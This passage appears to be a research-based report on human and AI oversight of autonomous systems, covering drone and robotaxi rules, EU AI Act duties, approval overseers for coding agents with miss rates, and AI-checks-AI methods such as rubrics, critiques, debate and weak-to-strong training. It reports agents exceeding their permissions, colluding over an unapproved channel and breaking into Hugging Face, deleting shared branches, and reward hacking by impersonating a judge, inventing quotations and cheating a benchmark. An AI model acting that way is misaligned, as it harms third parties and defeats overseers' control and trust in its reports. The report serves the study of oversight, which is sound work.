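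Companies with larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, while smaller ones could get a permit more quickly. A package delivery permit would allow up to 100 aircraft, according to the aviation lawyer Nilsson's summary in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025). With a fleet that small, a company would almost never recover the cost of developing its own AI overseer.

The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. The FAA would judge requests to fly several at once case by case, and a company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions", in Nilsson's wording. The emergency requirement limits the number most. A coordinator might comfortably watch 50 drones on a calm day, but if a sudden storm forces all of them to land, the safe number could be closer to five. Evidence from simulated emergencies would help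 an application, because an average intervention rate doesn't show how many drones a coordinator can handle in an emergency.

Software could do much of a coordinator's work, but the FAA fact sheet suggests that a person would still have to hold the position. Coordinators would have to pass a security assessment that may include fingerprints and an immigration check, and operators would have to record the names of the personnel assigned to each flight.

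It is less clear whether every operation needs a coordinator. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), describes coordinators as people a company appoints as needed. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that the draft would let one supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some situations, and that experts found the draft's treatment of supervision inconsistent in places. If the final rule makes coordinators optional for sufficiently automated fleets, a company could legally remove them as long as it kept a supervisor who answers for the operation.

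The proposed Part 108 would also make the company, through its supervisor, responsible for each flight. At present the remote pilot in command is personally responsible. The change suits a job in which nobody is flying any particular aircraft, and a company could not blame a coordinator to whom it had assigned too many drones.

None of this was law in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that a White House office had been reviewing the final rule since July 10 and that the FAA's legal deadline was December 7. The agency had already published its proposal almost a year late. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the latest delay partly to a government shutdown. Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, said the transportation secretary had wanted a full discussion of the risk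 of tying the rule to particular technologies. He also said that the published proposal "is very much what's coming", so the two positions are a reasonable basis for planning.

Until then, companies fly under waivers and exemptions. Under the proposal, regulators would stop issuing the main kind of waiver, and industry groups found no clear way for existing holders to move to the new rules, according to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm. A company that hires coordinators now may have to requalify its whole operation within a year or two.

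### Ratios in China and human oversight in the EU

China has gone further than the United States by setting a minimum ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles. The Ministry of Transport's trial safety guidelines for autonomous transport services, issued in December 2023, let fully autonomous taxis run without a safety officer on board only in designated areas and with the city government's consent. The operator must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles.

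A minimum like this removes most of the reason to automate. If the company has to pay for the officers anyway, an AI overseer saves no wages, though it may still make the answers faster or better. Pony.ai's fleet of 2,000 vehicles would need about 667 officers on duty under this minimum, while its stated ratio of 20 vehicles per assistant implies 100. The difference may arise because local authorities allow more vehicles per person than the national guidelines do, or because Pony.ai's assistants are not the same as the guidelines' safety officers. A company entering a Chinese city should find out which ratio applies before it prices the service, because the national minimum could make its staffing bill more than six times as high.

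The European Union's AI Act regulates the quality of human supervision but not the number of supervisors. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including those that select job applicants or judge creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26 requires companies using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

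An AI overseer cannot meet these duties alone, because it is not a natural person. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every decision. A company could let an AI overseer check all of an agent's work and pass doubtful cases to a person, if that person can understand and stop the system. Having an employee approve hundreds of outputs an hour without reading them would be a weak defence, since the law requires effective oversight.

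The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles and aircraft to the EU's separate rules for those products, so Article 14 does not apply directly to a robotaxi's driving software. Many office agents also fall outside the Act's high-risk list. Article 14 would probably not apply to the agent that matches invoices to payments, but it would apply to one that ranks job applicants, even if the invoices involve far more money.

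The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the Act's listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 does set a minimum number of people for one use. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A company could add an AI checker, but could not count it as one of the two.

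## How software agents are supervised now

Many office agents fall outside the EU's high-risk list, so the companies that build and use them largely decide who checks their work. The best evidence of their choices comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's Claude models and found that software engineering made up nearly half of a random sample of 998,481 agent actions by outside customers.

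Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a company's billing program and clean up afterwards. The agent reads and edits files, runs tests and downloads a software package. It deletes old branches, separate versions of the code where people work on changes. Finally, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. A person or a program can supervise the agent when the engineer sets its permissions, before it takes a risky action, while it runs, when it opens the pull request, and after something goes wrong.

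Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, checking moves to other points rather than disappearing. More then depends on what the agent is allowed to access, what record it leaves, and whether anyone can stop or undo an action. They looked for these controls in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described the record of its actions. Only six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described a checker independent of the agent, and two explained how to undo damage. Many others mentioned such controls without saying how they worked. One person did all the classifying. The audit also covers only published descriptions, and a company may have controls it never describes in public, so the results do not show how well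 anyone supervises agents.

### Setting permissions

The engineer or the employer sets an agent's permissions, and software enforces them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run commands. Anything beyond that, such as downloading a package from the internet, needs approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's internal agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed nobody's attention (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

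When these limits get in the way, people loosen them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything a program can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting that turns off all approval requests, and Codex has a similar one called Full Access.

Permissions also cannot determine what access a task justifies. The billing agent's password may open the live payments database, but as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a password only determines what is technically possible. Someone still has to judge whether fixing this bug justifies entering the database.

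### Approving risky actions

By default, Claude Code requests its user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says the volume of requests causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful person would approve most of them, and the 93% figure does not prove that people are tired or careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would rarely find out about the exceptions. Measuring fatigue would require the human miss rate (the share of bad actions that people let through), which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports.

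Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Anthropic reads this as growing trust, though some users may be changing a default they never liked. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener to delegate from the start.

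Both companies now offer an AI overseer that answers the requests in the user's place. Claude Code's version allows edits inside the project and harmless actions, such as reading files, without checking them. A fast filter checks everything else, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. Codex sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent, whose only job is to approve or refuse them.

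The companies have published miss rates and some evidence on false alarms, which are good actions that an overseer wrongly flags:

| AI overseer | Test cases | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | Ordinary agent actions at Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
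| Codex Auto-review | Invented actions that went beyond what the user wanted | not given | 9.7% missed |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented attacks using planted instructions | not given | 0.7% missed |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI's users had approved | not given | 0.9% refused |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic one here but also the least precise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They exclude actions that nobody noticed, and the overseer might miss a larger share of those.

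Anthropic could have had fewer misses by using the fast filter alone, which missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but also flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That suits a product meant to spare people interruptions, but a bank might prefer the fast filter alone and pay someone to handle the false alarms.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer correctly identified a deletion or overwrite as dangerous but treated a vague instruction, like the engineer's "clean up afterwards", as permission for it. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches on a shared server after misreading what its user wanted. The company says the overseer is a clear improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully.

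OpenAI's 0.9% is hard to interpret because the company measured its overseer against people's approvals. Some of the refusals may be false alarms, and others may have stopped dangerous requests that a tired person had approved. The 0.7% miss rate for planted instructions covers only the most serious attacks. It rose to 9.8% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, although the company considers most of the extra misses minor.

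People now step in mainly when the overseer keeps refusing an agent's requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 requests would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The overseer approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agents found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped for a person in three. Claude Code stops for its user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it shuts the agent down.

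Codex users can override a refusal by the AI overseer, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, an override allows only one retry of that exact action. The overseer also reviews the retry and can refuse again if company policy forbids the action, so users cannot always overrule it.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that none of this is a guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead the overseer into approving commands. The overseer also examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't catch harm done inside the sandbox.

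### Watching the agent run

Someone who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Newer Claude Code users interrupt in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

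This is a generous reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users give agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping something dangerous was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have done that. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering.

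Fewer interventions can also mean that an agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so a person should check at least a sample of those judgements before anyone relies on the trend.

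Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough for anyone to watch. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Few people can watch effectively for that long, so the engineer with the billing bug will probably do something else and come back.

Supervision then depends heavily on the agent asking for help. Like a robotaxi, it can ask only about problems it detects. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

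OpenAI also uses AI monitors to read its agents' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. By July 2026 these monitors covered a significant majority of the company's internal use of coding agents. People get involved only when a monitor raises an alert, much as they do at Waymo when there is a collision alert.

### Reviewing the result

A pull request lets a colleague read the changes before they are merged into the shared code. This review can catch a wrong billing formula, but it comes too late if the agent has already exposed a password or altered a shared branch.

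*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how a mid-sized software company handled a surge in such changes. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, those active at the end of the study opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI probably accounts for only part of the rise. By comparing each developer with others in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.46.

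The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. Automated review filled much of the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

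The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so roughly nine times as many had no human review.

The share of pull requests that were merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are little help in judging the quality of review. Reviewers decide what to merge, so careless review would keep the merge rate high. People revert a change only when they notice a fault and think it is serious enough. Neither rate captures undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify later.

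The AI reviewers may catch as many faults as people did. Alternatively, human review may never have prevented many reverts, or the faults may be present but not yet discovered. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knew which pull requests contained faults.

AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers paid less attention to all code, not just AI-written code, which fits a shortage of reviewers better than blind trust in AI.

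The evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably cause it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the shortfall.

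*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. People seem to work harder when they do review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

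OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that its AI reviewer flags only issues in the two most serious categories, to keep people's attention on them. Code that draws no objection may therefore still have faults, such as a small rounding error in the billing program.

### Investigating afterwards: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were not doing a job for a customer, but the case shows what happens when the earlier checks fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

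| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team | Misuse of an internal software service, after an outage the day before |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An intrusion, which it disclosed publicly |
| July 19 | An automated alert at OpenAI | Unusual activity involving the internal service's credentials |
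| July 20 | OpenAI's investigators | The link between their agents and Hugging Face |

The break-in began on July 11, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face had gone public four days before OpenAI recognised this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The first warning signs appeared in late May, more than seven weeks before OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the break-in.

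Of the five supervisory tasks, sorting and diagnosis failed completely, while noticing failed only in part. The people who led the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service, fixed it and let the tests resume.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI failed to monitor its most dangerous tests while it monitored everyday coding, and no improvement in the monitor's accuracy could have fixed that.

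OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. About 1,200 agents took part in the unapproved communication between July 7 and 13, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Three people could not have read everything that so many agents did, so an investigation on this scale has to rely on samples or on AI to search the records.

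OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity in the most severe cases unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 150 every half-hour. At that rate, a person who meets the deadline may still be too late. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases by itself.

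### A separate job or an added duty

So far, supervising coding agents looks like a duty added to people's existing jobs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid, which adds to the work of checking the code. Only 14% use agents to assign review work to other agents, the surveyed practice closest to managing a fleet of agents. The survey also found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the growing volume of code.

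OpenAI's arrangements are similar, with alerts going to researchers and engineers rather than to a dedicated pool like Waymo's. Programmers may be a special case, because they reviewed one another's work long before they had agents. An accounts department without that habit might find it easier to make supervision someone's full-time job.

Time spent supervising is harder to measure when it is an added duty than when it is a shift in an operations centre. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a usage study by Anthropic, but that total does not separate supervision from other work. Review time is easier to estimate. If a colleague spent 15 minutes on every pull request, the average developer's pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied would take about 11 hours a month to review, up from about five before. The true increase is probably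 larger, because the typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

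## Ways to have one AI check another

A company whose agents open more pull requests than its staff can read may want an AI model to do more of the checking. That model may be only as capable as the agent it checks, or weaker. This can still work, because checking work is often easier than doing it.

A software function that took an hour to write may take a second to test, and the program that runs the tests needs no understanding of the code. Formal proofs can also be checked mechanically. Anthropic says that Claude spent 11 days writing a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks every step, so people don't have to trust Claude's reasoning and only have to confirm that the theorem it proved is the one they meant.

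A plan for a three-year research project has no such test. Its weakness may be an unstated causal assumption, and a reviewer may need to know nearly as much as the planner to notice it. The results will eventually show whether the plan was good, but only after the money has been spent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the scoping of research projects as an example of a "fuzzier" task that is hard to verify.

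Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared how well models solve programming problems and logic puzzles with how well they check answers to them. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems. When judging whether a given answer was right, they were correct 76% to 91% of the time. Approving every answer would have been correct roughly 60% to 74% of the time, so the gain from checking is real but not huge.

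Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose an agent changes a billing program so that customers who cancel partway through a month pay only for the days they used. Its code divides the monthly price by 30 and multiplies by the number of days used. On a $31 plan, someone who cancels on the last day of January pays $32.03, more than the full monthly price. The existing tests all pass because they use only dates in April, which has 30 days. An AI overseer would have to catch this fault some other way.

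### Grading against written criteria

In the simplest method, the overseer receives the task, the finished work and a rubric (a list of written criteria). It marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program turns the marks into a score. A developer can often instruct a general-purpose model to do the grading without special training. A company can use the score to accept or reject work, and a developer can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

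Suppose the rubric for the billing change requires that the tests pass, that customers who leave earlier pay less, and that the code is readable. The faulty change meets all three criteria. A fourth criterion, that the charge is right in months of every length, would probably catch the fault, but only someone who had already thought of the problem would write it.

Grading against a rubric works only if the rubric covers what matters and the grader applies it correctly. AI graders can be fairly good at applying specific criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI grader agreed with human markers, two of the paper's authors, on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. Broader judgements are harder. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI graders with panels of three experts who chose between outputs of AI research assistants. The best grader matched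 the panel's majority 75.3% of the time, while a majority vote of three AI graders matched it only 69.2% of the time. The statistics in both papers imply that chance would have produced about 55% agreement.

Coverage is the weaker point of rubrics written by AI models. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples that omit an essential criterion, so that a poor answer gets full marks. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made AI graders agree more with one another, but not with people. A unanimous grade from several AI graders therefore doesn't show that people would give the same grade.

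The main objection is that a model trained on a grader's scores learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a score as the sum of the work's true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, flattery and claims that the work is correct. Training raises whichever part is easiest to raise. When the score rises but the work does not improve, this is called reward hacking.

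In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged without an answer key whether each final answer was right. The trained model's scores kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had begun to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

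One way to counter such tricks is to add criteria against them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that did so, but cites a concern that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the model changes. Another way is to use real outcomes. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) combined rubrics with records of whether an agent's code was still in use later. It found these records necessary, and more informative than records of whether someone had merged the code. For the billing program, the equivalent would be refunds and complaints, though they arrive after customers have paid too much.

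### Critiques for a human judge

A critic model sees the same task and the same work, but it writes down specific faults instead of giving a score. A person then decides whether the faults are real. For the billing change, a good critique would be that the code charges $32.03 for a $31 plan in January. A reviewer can confirm that with a calculator in seconds, even if they would never have found it themselves. The method depends on the critic finding real faults and the person recognising invented ones.

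Developers can use software tests to train critics. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used 18,820 programming problems, a critic comments on a program, another model revises it, and the researchers test the revision. Critics can also learn from a stronger model's critiques, as the small critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) did from Claude Opus 4.6. They advised six larger coding agents every five or ten steps and raised the share of tasks the agents solved by 5.6% to 16.0%. Because the critics' training material came from a stronger model, this is not clear evidence that a weak model can supervise a strong one on its own.

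In the best-known experiment on critiques, which used models that are now outdated, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics in 2024 that caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. According to a summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. The critics also found mistakes in training data that people had rated flawless.

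The AI critics also invented bugs, which is the main objection to the method. An invented bug wastes a reviewer's time, and a reviewer who believes it may break working code. McAleese and colleagues found that a person working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone, but this helps only where the person can still follow the code.

It is less clear whether the method will keep up with stronger agents. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but also become better critics. For the method to keep working, the critic must improve at least as fast as the work gets harder to criticise, and the person must still understand its criticisms.

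### Debate between two models

Debate adds a reply to the critique. Two models argue for opposing positions, usually over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. If developers use debate for training, they reward each model for winning and leave the judge unchanged.

In the billing case, the agent might defend its code by claiming that the customer contract treats every month as 30 days. The critic replies by quoting a clause that refers to "the number of days in the month". The judge then only has to read that clause in the contract, not understand the code. If the judge doesn't look it up, the model more willing to make up a quotation has an advantage.

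In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize the central idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose one model claims a result for a calculation with a million steps, and another disputes it. The first states the value at the halfway point, and the second says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

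Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, debate with optimal play can answer questions in the class PSPACE with a judge limited to polynomial time. Roughly, a judge who can take only a manageable number of steps can settle questions that might take anyone working alone an astronomical number.

#### Whether the honest side can win

The proof assumes perfect debaters. On a hard question, an honest debater may be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to find the faulty step, which leaves the judge nothing to check. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published two theoretical replies. Their 2023 version of debate lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with vastly more. In their 2025 version, prover–estimator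 debate, one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

The honest side of a debate has a winning strategy under the theory's assumptions, but ordinary training may never find it. Guan and Hou tested prover–estimator debate in *When Debate Fails* (2026) and found that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that gave the judge no information.

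#### What the early experiments found

Most early experiments created a gap between debaters and judge in knowledge rather than in ability. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge couldn't see, and argued over a question about it. In the version that *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, they could support their arguments with certified quotations, and a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge may ask it questions.

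In 2022, very short debates did not help judges. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy, and Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that it also helped weaker AI judges, more so when the debaters were more persuasive. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate without any text hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate then did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. Debate's earlier success had probably come partly from supplying quotations the judge lacked.

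The comparison with consultancy matters in practice because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In the 2022 experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people did better with an unreliable assistant than alone, but nobody had told that assistant to defend wrong answers.

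#### What newer models changed

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, and by design about half of them began with a false general belief about it. Asked to choose the correct statement out of two, 41.3% did so before the debate and 57.6% did so afterwards. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way.

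AI judges gained less from debate than people did. With no false belief to start from, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The AI judges had less room to improve, and they remained more accurate than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people. A company choosing a judge should consider both its final accuracy and how much debate improves that accuracy.

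Elasky and colleagues explain some of the mixed results. One model answered a problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and the judge could see everything. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairings.

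In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves once they had a critic to read. In one pairing, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest two easy tests before deployment: whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

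In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only one critique gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. A company labelling finished work may therefore need only a single critique.

The 2026 evidence is more favourable to debate when it is used for training. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic, played by the same model under a different instruction. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic each earned a reward equal to their share of the votes. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Holding the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

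#### Persuasive but false arguments

The most common objection to debate is that it rewards persuasion, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports this. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and it invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the weaker judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic only for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to identify correct solutions quite accurately. This suggests that convincing a weaker judge of the truth takes different skills from recognizing it.

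Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though this left out some explanation. Jiang and colleagues propose changing the goal instead. In their method, two models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may change its answer. Weak judges using this method were right 62.1% of the time on expert-level questions, against 49.2% with ordinary debate. The method is a promising way to catch honest mistakes, but it assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, so it gives no protection against a model that intends to deceive.

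### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Weak-to-strong training does not check each piece of work. It uses a weak supervisor's judgements to train a stronger model, which could then do the work or check other models. It goes as follows:

1. A weak model, standing in for a human supervisor, labels a set of cases, for example as good or bad answers.
2. Developers train a strong model on those labels, mistakes included.
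3. They test both models on new cases with known answers, along with a copy of the strong model that learned from correct labels.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the gap recovered is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the strong model is no better than the weak one, and a negative value means it is worse.

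Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), their main finding was that strong models consistently surpassed their weak supervisors. This can happen because the strong model may already have the relevant ability, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. It also requires that the weak model's errors don't form a pattern the strong model can learn. If the weak model always approves the division by 30, the strong model may learn to approve it too.

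Later results are less consistent. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a standard version of the method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions but −11% on yes-or-no reading questions. Using the strong model's own answers to questions it probably knew raised these figures to 65% and 15%. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025) found that the basic method often leaves the student worse than its teachers when new cases differ from the training cases. This is a serious problem for supervision because unusual cases tend to matter most. Their remedy, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak teachers, beat other methods by more than 30% on such cases.

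*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* compared AI agents with human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning known methods on a test of predicting which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had unlimited attempts and saw their score each time, so some of the gain may come from tuning to the test. But their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code.

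Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods in its production training of Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant improvement. Some agents had also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher. The researchers had the correct answers, so they were able to catch and disqualify such entries.

### Chains of overseers

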